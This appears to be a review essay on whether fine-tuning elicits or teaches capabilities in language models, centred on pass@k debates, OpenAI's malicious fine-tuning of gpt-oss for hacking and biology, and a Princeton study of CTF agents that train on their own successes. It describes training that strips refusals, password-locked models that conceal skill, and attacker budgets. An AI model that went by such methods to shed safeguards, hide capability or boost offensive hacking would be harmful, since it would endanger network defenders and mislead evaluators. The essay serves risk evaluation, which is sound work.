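*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute by applying this test to models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models (the models before that training) included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

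With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) declined. Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it stopped solving some that it had solved only rarely.

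A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a set of tests. They also raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match its base model's, in case training had merely made it repetitive. This helped a little, but the base model still did better.

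Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model still scored well above its base model at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning of the time could not.

Some replies dispute the result, and others dispute its interpretation. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL as the main opposing case. In that study, Liu and colleagues argue that much longer reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

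A second reply is that the overall score hides gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial share became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so pass@256 for the whole set could stay flat or fall even as the model learned to solve new ones.

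A base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time, and 256 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. Some problems would therefore become "newly solvable" if the experimenters just ran the base model again without fine-tuning, and a convincing study needs to show how many.

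Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to get stuck. Common algorithms compare each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems that would require it to learn something new.

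Their remedy is to give the model a few worked solutions from a teacher before each round of reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds they chose 20 problems: ten that the model could solve only after somewhat more than 32 attempts, and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The base models had failed every attempt in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between gains and losses.

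In the same experiments, the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@256 varied widely between models, although the average change of −0.5 points appears to support Yue and colleagues. The Llama model's pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, while Qwen3-8B improved on all three benchmarks, including a rise from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME competition problems. Before training, however, Qwen3-8B had scored below the older Qwen2.5-7B on all three, even with 256 attempts, which suggests that something other than a lack of mathematical skill was limiting its scores.

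*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the general question of whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities is ill-posed, because the answer depends on what the base model starts with. It distinguishes having the component skills from being able to reach a complete solution. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already reached some complete solutions. When a model had only the component skills, the experimenters first had to show it how to combine them. Once it began to succeed occasionally, reinforcement learning produced large gains. This fits most of the evidence on mathematics fairly well, including the poor results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the hardest problems and Cai and colleagues' success with a few worked solutions.

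### Tasks with many steps

The dispute began with problems that a model answers in one go, but a hacking agent runs a command, reads the result and then decides what to do next. More attempts don't help if each one ends too soon. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. In the paper's example, a model has to look up the nationality of a film's director. It needs one search to find the director and another to find the nationality, so with T = 1 it will fail however large k is.

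In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning on 200 problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 test questions that needed two dependent searches, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. A model trained on demonstrations for the same 200 problems solved only 73.

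Zhai and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do, but the numbers are too small to support that claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur more than a fifth of the time. The trained model also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems without the tool, which they left out of the training as a control. The gap between the two training methods is more convincing, because reinforcement learning solved nine two-search questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved.

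*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and stronger evidence. It compared base and trained agents on four interactive benchmarks, including programming, tool use and database queries. The trained agents stayed ahead as k grew, unlike the models Yue and colleagues studied. When the agents had only a few turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

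Zhu and colleagues then put both agents in the same situations and scored their next actions. On the programming benchmark, the trained agent did better in 46.8% of situations, so its individual decisions were no better on average. It was better at recovering from mistakes. After the experimenters inserted a wrong action, the trained agent chose the better next step 67.3% of the time and finished 38.5% of those tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base agent. They also found that the base model might well have taken most of the trained agent's individual actions, but was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

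When fine-tuning makes an agent more reliable at each step of a long task, it is hard to say whether the agent has learned something new. Consider an invented task of 32 steps, the length of the cyber range "The Last Ones", in which one failed step ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish about once in 90,000 attempts, while an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 29. Given 256 attempts each (k = 256), the first agent would almost certainly never finish and the second almost certainly would at least once, so the pass@k test would indicate a new capability. Yet the first agent may be able to do every step that the second can, only less reliably.

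The change matters as much to someone defending a network as if the agent had learned a new technique. But the difference matters to an evaluator who wants to know how easily others could repeat it, because teaching an agent to be careful and recover from errors might take much less training than teaching it to find a kind of flaw it has never recognised. Pass@k on whole tasks can't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement. Testing the base model from partway through a task would help, since it would show which steps the model can do once the earlier ones are done for it.

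### When the two measures disagree

A password-locked model that produces random text without its password will fail at any practical k, so by the second measure it can't reach the solution. Yet one demonstration may restore most of its performance, so by the first measure it had almost nothing to learn. The experimenters know that the first measure is right in this case. Failure at large k is therefore poor evidence that a capability is absent, at least in a model that might be hiding it.

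The results of Cai and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. They interpret the rise in pass@256 as evidence that training extended what the models could do. But their teacher supplied only about 60 worked solutions in three rounds, and the work on excess description length shows that a few examples can bring out a skill the model already had. Nobody has computed how many bits those solutions contributed, and the formula doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that followed.

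The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. A model might solve a type of problem once in 500 attempts but still need thousands of examples to solve it reliably. The skill would count as latent under pass@k, while a bit count would make the fine-tuning look more like teaching. An attacker who can fail many times with little consequence, as when searching a downloaded program for flaws, could use such a skill without any fine-tuning.

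Success at large k is the stronger of the two kinds of evidence, provided that someone checks for lucky guesses and cheating. A low EDL is also good evidence if the evaluator has scored only the answers, and it works even on a model that never succeeds before training. A high EDL or a run of failures is much weaker evidence, because a better algorithm or a larger budget might change either result.

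No published study appears to have used either measure to separate eliciting from teaching in agents that carry out cyberattacks. One likely reason is the amount of compute required. Even at 30 million tokens each, the minimum for finishing "The Last Ones" in AISI's tests, 256 attempts would take nearly 8 billion tokens for one model on one task.

The nearest case is *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on cryptography puzzles and reported pass@8. In the best runs, the score rose by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but eight attempts are too few to show where the gain came from. A base model that solved a puzzle once in 100 attempts would have a pass@8 of about 8% and a pass@256 of about 92%. The improvement came within the first 50 training steps, and the paper links it to a prompt that directed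 the model to make proper tool calls. Much of what the model learned may have been how to use the tools, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the cryptography it already knew.

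## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model (gpt-oss from here on) to be as dangerous as they could make it, once for biology and once for hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

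Before OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Under the model card's broader standard, a test should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

The biology scores rose substantially, but the hacking scores barely changed. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, so the reason the hacking scores stayed flat is important.

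### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect hacking tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further.

OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could therefore buy computing on roughly the scale of the original training run, and would mainly lack the data and the know-how. Most criminal groups presumably have less money than this, while a large intelligence service has more.

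OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) points out that OpenAI's attacker model omits attackers who start from weights that someone else has already retrained. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights. A security company could do the same to improve the model's hacking skill.

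OpenAI's team had an advantage over its imagined attacker because it used the internal reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. But the team had less time than an attacker with the weights, who faces no deadline. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

### Training on easier puzzles and testing on harder ones

The training used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. It also used reinforcement learning on CTF challenges.

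Wallace and colleagues took their challenges from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional sets, plus an uncategorised one. They used these sets as follows:

- The high school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, 264 in all, were for training. They covered cryptography, reverse engineering, web applications and several other areas.
- Cybench, a public CTF benchmark, was for early stopping, which means watching the score on a separate set of tasks to decide when to end the training. The team first dropped the Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets.
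- The professional challenges were for the final test, and the model never trained on them.

The experiment on Oak had no separate set for early stopping, which inflated its result somewhat.

The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. Because people publish solutions to old CTF challenges, the team used o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI, to search for sites with solutions or source code for each challenge, and blocked every site it found. The team also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or its name, unless the name was a generic term. The researchers saw no cheating with the browser.

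For each challenge OpenAI ran 16 attempts and used them to calculate pass@12.

The team also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. The medium range requires breaking into an online shop by moving between several machines and exploiting different weaknesses. The easy ones require either one harder technique or a chain of simpler ones. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan as a hint, or with part of the solution's code. The tests had no human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs.

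### A flat result

Malicious fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional capture-the-flag challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on the cyber ranges.

OpenAI's two accounts conflict on whether any model solved a range with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero on the ranges "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI's model card, published the same day, reports that no model solved any range even with them. The difference matters because a success with hints would show that a model could carry out an attack it couldn't plan.

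The team then tried other ways to raise the CTF score. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor to o3, and again on versions that gpt-oss had reworded in its own style, in case the unfamiliar phrasing made the originals harder to learn from. It also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

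An attacker can also simply try more often. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the pass@k scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt. If α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. If α is below 1, further attempts help less than independent ones would, as happens when a model keeps making the same mistake. From this curve, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

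Repeating the same mistakes can greatly increase the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a model solves a challenge 20% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would need seven to have at least a 75% chance of solving the challenge at least once. For the same model to need 367, α would have to be about 0.31.

The estimate of 367 attempts is rough. If the curve is based on the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, the estimate extrapolates to more than 20 times as many attempts. A caption in the paper also puts the number of attempts needed to reach 50% in the "hundreds". This seems inconsistent with the formula, under which a model that needs 367 attempts to reach 75% should reach 50% in fewer than 200, and in far fewer if α is low.

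Wallace and colleagues think that well-resourced attackers might be able to make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### What worked in biology

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline.

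Neither removing refusals nor training with a browser, the two easiest ways to improve the model, helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Any gain therefore had to come from better use of existing skill or from new skill.

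### Had earlier training already brought out the skill?

Wallace and colleagues favour this explanation. They didn't expect a little more training to change much, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including tool use.

One demonstration by a stronger model was enough to reveal Oak's hidden hacking skill. If gpt-oss had been hiding skill in the same way, the successful solutions from o3's precursor should have exposed it, but neither they nor the reinforcement learning did. It's reasonable to conclude that gpt-oss had no large reserve of CTF skill that a little training could reveal.

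In the team's own analysis, most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools would run, wasted time on slow commands, abandoned promising approaches, guessed at answers too early, or had trouble with the format of tool calls. On the ranges, it made too little use of its hints. Wallace and colleagues take this as a reason why cyber training didn't help, since the model had already had so much general training as an agent. But fine-tuning is supposed to correct just these kinds of errors, and they remained after malicious fine-tuning, so the model may still have had some skill that its score didn't reflect.

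These errors may reflect the limits of a model of this size and generation, in which case an attacker would face them too. They may instead need a different remedy. Wallace and colleagues mention, but didn't test, scaffolds that help an agent track its progress and delegate parts of a task to other agents. Other researchers have found that such scaffolds improve performance on security tasks. If general carelessness holds the model back, an attacker also wouldn't need much hacking data to fix it. Many companies train models to be more reliable agents for ordinary reasons, and some publish the weights.

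Using pass@12 may also have hidden some improvement. If a model solves a challenge in 20% of independent attempts, its pass@12 on that challenge is already 93%. Doubling its success rate to 40% raises pass@12 only to 99.8%. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. Pass@12 is poorly suited to detecting that kind of improvement, which would matter to an attacker who gets only one try.

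### Was the training too small or too narrow?

Early stopping is some evidence that the training wasn't too short, because the team would have had a reason to continue if the Cybench score had still been climbing. However, this applies only to more training on the same 264 challenges, and a larger or more varied collection might have improved the model further.

Wallace and colleagues list their data among the study's limitations. They describe it as fairly small, with good coverage of cryptography but no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could spend part of it on hiring experts to write better tasks.

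The difficulty of the challenges may have been a bigger problem than their number. The professional ones were all in the test set, so the model practised only on easier or uncategorised ones. OpenAI no longer reports scores on high school CTFs because they are too easy to be informative. Challenges that easy can also be nearly useless for reinforcement learning, because a model learns as little from a challenge it always solves as from one it always fails. The team didn't report how many of the 264 challenges gave the model so little to learn from. Holding out the hardest set was a sensible way to get a clean test, but an attacker wouldn't need one and would train on all the challenges.

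Nor did any of the training resemble the ranges, since the model practised only on puzzles.

METR, an outside reviewer, found some weaknesses and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the seven on bringing out the model's capabilities but only two of the six on additional tests. In response to the review, OpenAI also tested the method of choosing among several next steps in the cyber experiments, but it declined to use the method in all of its evaluations because it expected little further gain. METR couldn't look for some other weaknesses because its main review used transcripts from a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR's only resulting change was to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

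The flat result is therefore decent evidence about what an attacker could do with a few hundred easy and moderate CTFs, but much weaker evidence about what they could do with thousands of hard ones.

### Were the ranges too hard to show progress?

This is probably right for the ranges. When every model scores zero, the test can't distinguish a model that fails at the first step from one that fails at the last. Malicious fine-tuning could have moved gpt-oss from failing at the first step to failing at the last without changing its score.

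As with the mathematics problems, repeated failure doesn't rule out some ability, since 30 failed trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. A model with that success rate would have a 70% chance of solving the range at least once in 12 attempts. This is an extreme case, and failure on all five ranges makes it much less likely that the model's success rate was that high on every one. A count of completed steps, which AISI keeps for "The Last Ones", would have been more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

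Still, an absolute score of zero is of some use in deciding whether to release a model. Wallace and colleagues argue that a bad score on the ranges strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself, though a good score wouldn't prove that it was dangerous. Their ranges were simpler than real corporate networks, so if gpt-oss couldn't complete an easy one, it was unlikely to break into a company without help in August 2025. The argument doesn't extend to a human attacker who uses the model for the parts of an attack it does well.

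The difficulty of the ranges can't explain the CTF result, since the models solved some of the professional challenges and could have solved more. On the CTFs, the main obstacle to detecting progress was noise. The confidence intervals on some tests were several percentage points wide, and widest on the cyber tests, so a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed, though a gain of 20 points would have been clear.

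The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. Gpt-oss probably had little CTF skill that was easy to elicit, the training set gave it few chances to learn more, and scores on the ranges could not have reflected partial progress. OpenAI describes the scores in its model card as likely lower bounds, although the title of its study refers to a worst case.

### The argument for releasing the weights

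A developer can judge whether a release is too risky by its absolute risk or its marginal risk. *Absolute risk* is all the risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. *Marginal risk* is the risk that its release adds to what existing models already make possible. A model that could help thousands of people break into hospitals would have a high absolute risk, but the marginal risk of releasing it would be small if everyone already had an equally capable model.

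OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk. On absolute risk, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss didn't reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the marginal risk was small, and they emphasize this more in the later version of their paper, for the conference ICLR 2026. The new abstract describes the net new harm from release as "limited", whereas the original reported that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

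Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. This makes sense if the comparison is with other open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw those either, and an attacker without access to gpt-oss would still have them.

The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) in biology, but its only baseline in the cyber tests was o3. The model card likewise addresses whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of open models in biology, but not in cyber. Wallace and colleagues' reason is that even o3 was well below High in cyber, so there was less to worry about.

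OpenAI's o3 is a poor baseline for marginal risk because OpenAI kept control of it and has no control over gpt-oss. o3 does indicate what was available to attackers in August 2025, since they could already use it and it refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks. But an attacker who moves from o3 to a slightly weaker model that nobody can monitor may be better off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss had over 3 million downloads a month.

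The cyber case for release therefore rests mostly on absolute risk. The tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, which was well below High. The margins of error are too wide for the three-point gap to firmly establish that gpt-oss was worse than o3, and OpenAI calls their performance "comparable" in its model card. The argument hardly changes if the two were level, because gpt-oss would still have been below High.

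The threshold is harder to check. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating and classified the request as urgent, but reports that OpenAI hasn't published any. OpenAI described the decision as holistic and later told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, which it didn't share. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did badly on the cyber tests, but they can't tell how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to withhold it.

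### Rivals that nobody fine-tuned

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss that they had fine-tuned to be dangerous with rival models that they had not given the same training or tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rival models' worst-case capabilities.

Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals tends to overstate how much releasing gpt-oss adds to what attackers can do. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 45 on some test and an untuned rival scores 42. The release then seems to add three points. If fine-tuning raised the rival's score to 50, the release would add nothing. An attacker can always use the rival without fine-tuning it, so its best performance can't be below 42. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most differences in the setup favoured their own model, and that a rival that still came out ahead must really be more capable.

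This reasoning holds only if 45 is the best gpt-oss can do. If OpenAI trained it badly and a patient attacker could raise its score to 58, gpt-oss would beat even the fine-tuned rival by eight points, whereas the published comparison showed a gap of three. Marginal risk is the difference between two maximum scores, and the test found only a lower bound for each, so the difference between the measured scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound on marginal risk.

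Two models with the same score might also respond very differently to fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores don't measure ease of fine-tuning. The only way to measure it is to give every model the same training, which they say they didn't have the capacity to do. A fair test wouldn't necessarily require a seven-figure budget for each rival. Even a small identical training run on gpt-oss and two other models would have shown whether one of them improved unusually fast.

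The study doesn't include even the lopsided comparison for cyber. It's quite possible that DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 was already as good at CTFs as gpt-oss in August 2025, which would have strengthened OpenAI's case, but the study contains no evidence on this.

### When small steps add up

Marginal risk depends on when a developer measures it, because the release of other models can lower it without making the developer's own model any safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them partway through the work. The new models' performance in biology lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

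Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities up to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump. For example, if the best open-weight model scored 30 on a test of hacking skill, and ten developers in turn each released a model that scored four points more than the last, each could truthfully claim a small marginal risk. But the tenth model would score 70, and anyone could download it. For this reason, they recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

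*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, raises the same concern. It recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable. These reviews would help only if some developer were prepared to stop releasing models when the absolute level of risk got too high, even though its competitors' models were nearly as capable, and judging releases by marginal risk gives each developer a reason not to stop.

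A comparison with the models available on release day leaves out the value of delay. A year's delay could give defenders time to fix a great many flaws, even if advanced cyber-capable AI will almost certainly become available worldwide, as OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity action plan. The serious argument against delay is that if dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, a developer that holds back its model prevents little harm and gives up the model's benefits, including those to defenders.

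### The scores are now history

The absolute part of OpenAI's argument applied to the models of mid-2025, and closed models have since become far more capable. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra that same month after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Open-weight models have also improved quickly.

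A developer therefore can't cite the flat result for gpt-oss as evidence that fine-tuning adds little to a current model's hacking skill. A more capable base model solves more of the hard challenges at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. It might also have fewer of the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, and so gain more from security practice. Or it might already have had so much of that practice that more would add little. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

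Since then, no developer, including OpenAI, appears to have fine-tuned its own open-weight model for hacking before release and published the scores. OpenAI has released another open-weight model, gpt-oss-safeguard, but it is a specialised tool for judging content against a written safety policy.

Worst-case fine-tuning tests are recommended more widely than they are run. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models and list them among the field's unsolved technical problems. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release and cite OpenAI's study as an example.

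Z.AI, which helped to write that framework, has released its own models in stages. With GLM-5.3, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an interface, and finally published the weights. A staged release gives a developer time to react to problems before the weights are public. But the partners are testing only the version Z.AI gave them unless they also retrain the model.

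## Princeton's test of what a small attacker budget can buy

OpenAI planned for an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, asked how much an attacker could do by renting one H100 chip for eight hours, which costs less than $36.

Wei and colleagues' attacker starts with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, in a ready-made scaffold for CTF challenges. The attacker gets no help from experts, stronger models or published solutions. The researchers chose this rule partly for legal reasons, because outside help would make it harder to tell how much of the danger came from the model. The rule also makes the study useful for distinguishing between eliciting skills the model already has and teaching it new ones, since it has no expert or stronger model to learn from.

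Wei and colleagues used three sets of challenges. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high school students, NYU CTF from a university competition, and Cybench from four harder contests. In a single run of up to 20 rounds (a round is one action and its result), the agent solved on average about 20 of the 36 InterCode test tasks, but only 6.5 of the 200 NYU tasks and 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks. They tried retries and longer runs on all three sets, but tested their other methods only on InterCode.

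### Why hacking suits self-improvement

A model can improve without a teacher if there is a way to tell which of its attempts worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this self-training as distillation in which the model is its own teacher, and notes that it works best when outputs are easy to check.

Hackers can often tell whether an attack has worked, both in CTFs and in the real world. For example, an attacker who breaks into an account can see that they have access. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with programming, where good tests take a lot of work to write and code that passes them may still be bad. Attackers also have money to spend on repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings in over a billion dollars a year.

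AISI similarly found that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by testing an exploit, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On a set of medical tasks, the extra computing soon stopped helping.

The check has two weaknesses. It gives little help after a failure because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a failed exploit may produce only a dropped connection or silence. It also doesn't show how the model got the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that researchers train on successful runs without examining the path the model took, so lucky guesses and shortcuts can end up in the training data alongside real solutions.

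### Targets that reset and targets that don't

Wei and colleagues call a target *non-stateful* if the attacker can restart from the same point after every failure, as with a downloaded program. A *stateful* target, like a live network, keeps the effects of earlier attempts, such as a blocked address or closer logging.

They therefore score the two kinds of target differently, using pass@k for a target that resets and setting k to 1 for a live target.

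The division is less strict in practice, because an attacker who learns enough about a live system can build a copy and have the model practise on it. The real attack still has to work the first time, but the model can get a lot of relevant training beforehand. Wei and colleagues treat their InterCode development tasks as a stand-in for such a copy.

Even with only one attempt, an attacker has an easier task in a CTF challenge than in a live attack, because nobody is defending the target. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when nobody was defending and none against the best defence. But on a simulated company network, a smaller defending model lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost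 with no defender, even though it noticed the attacker quickly.

### Five things the attacker can change

Wei and colleagues let their attacker change five things:

- **The number of attempts.** The agent tries the same target again from the beginning.
- **The length of each attempt.** The agent gets more rounds before the run ends.
- **The prompt.** After a failure, the model reads the record of its own run and writes advice for the next attempt.
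- **The model's weights.** The model trains on its own successful runs.
- **The workflow.** The model rewrites part of its own scaffold, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on practice tasks.

An attacker can use compute on the target itself by making more attempts, running longer attempts or improving the prompts. Self-training and workflow changes use compute beforehand, and their benefits can carry over to other targets.

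Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier evaluations, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK and US government institutes. Most allowed several attempts, up to 30 in Anthropic's case, but none let the model refine its prompts, train on its own successes or rewrite its workflow.

### Training on 33 successful runs

For the self-training experiment, Wei and colleagues removed ten broken tasks from InterCode and split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They kept the mix of difficulty the same in both groups, judging difficulty by how often the untrained agent solved each task.

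The agent attempted each development task once and solved 33. The team then fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful runs for five or ten epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the 36 held-out tasks.

After five epochs, the model did better than the original on the held-out tasks at every number of attempts. Wei and colleagues were surprised that so few examples produced this improvement. They plot it as a curve but don't state its size.

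But the paper's analysis of failures shows no improvement from training. Out of 36 test tasks, the original agent failed 16.2 on average, the model trained for five epochs failed 16.8, and the one trained for ten failed 16.6. These differences are too small to show that training did harm, since the paper's two figures for the original agent, 15.1 failures in one analysis and 16.2 in another, differ by more. But the results also give reason to doubt that training helped much, at least for an attacker with only one try.

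The evidence for a loss of variety is somewhat better. The model trained for ten epochs solved more development tasks on the first try than the model trained for five, but with many attempts it did worse on both the development and test tasks. It also got stuck more often, failing 1.8 test tasks while repeating the same command, compared with 0.9, although both numbers are very small.

Yue and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Whether such training helps an attacker depends on the target. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training raises its chance of success to 100% on one task but lowers it to 10% on the other, its pass@1 rises to 55% and its pass@10 falls to about 83%. The trained model would be the better choice against a live network, where the attacker may get only one attempt, but the original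 would be better for searching a downloaded program, where the attacker can try many times.

### What a model can learn from itself

Self-training on successful runs is the cleanest design so far for testing whether fine-tuning can elicit hacking skill from an ordinary model. When a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, as in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), it might improve by learning a new technique from them. In the Princeton test, the Qwen model trained only on commands it had already produced. The automatic check added only a yes or no for each development task, or at most 54 bits in total.

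The model could still have learned a little from the challenges themselves. The runs include the output of its commands, so it could have learned which tools were installed or what a flag in this competition looks like. Over many rounds of self-training, a model could also build on each new success and eventually reach solutions it could hardly have found at the start, but one round on 33 runs gives it little opportunity to do so.

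Even a clear improvement might have come from better formatting or more persistence rather than greater skill at finding flaws. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, the share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 training steps, so better formatting can account for much of a small model's early progress.

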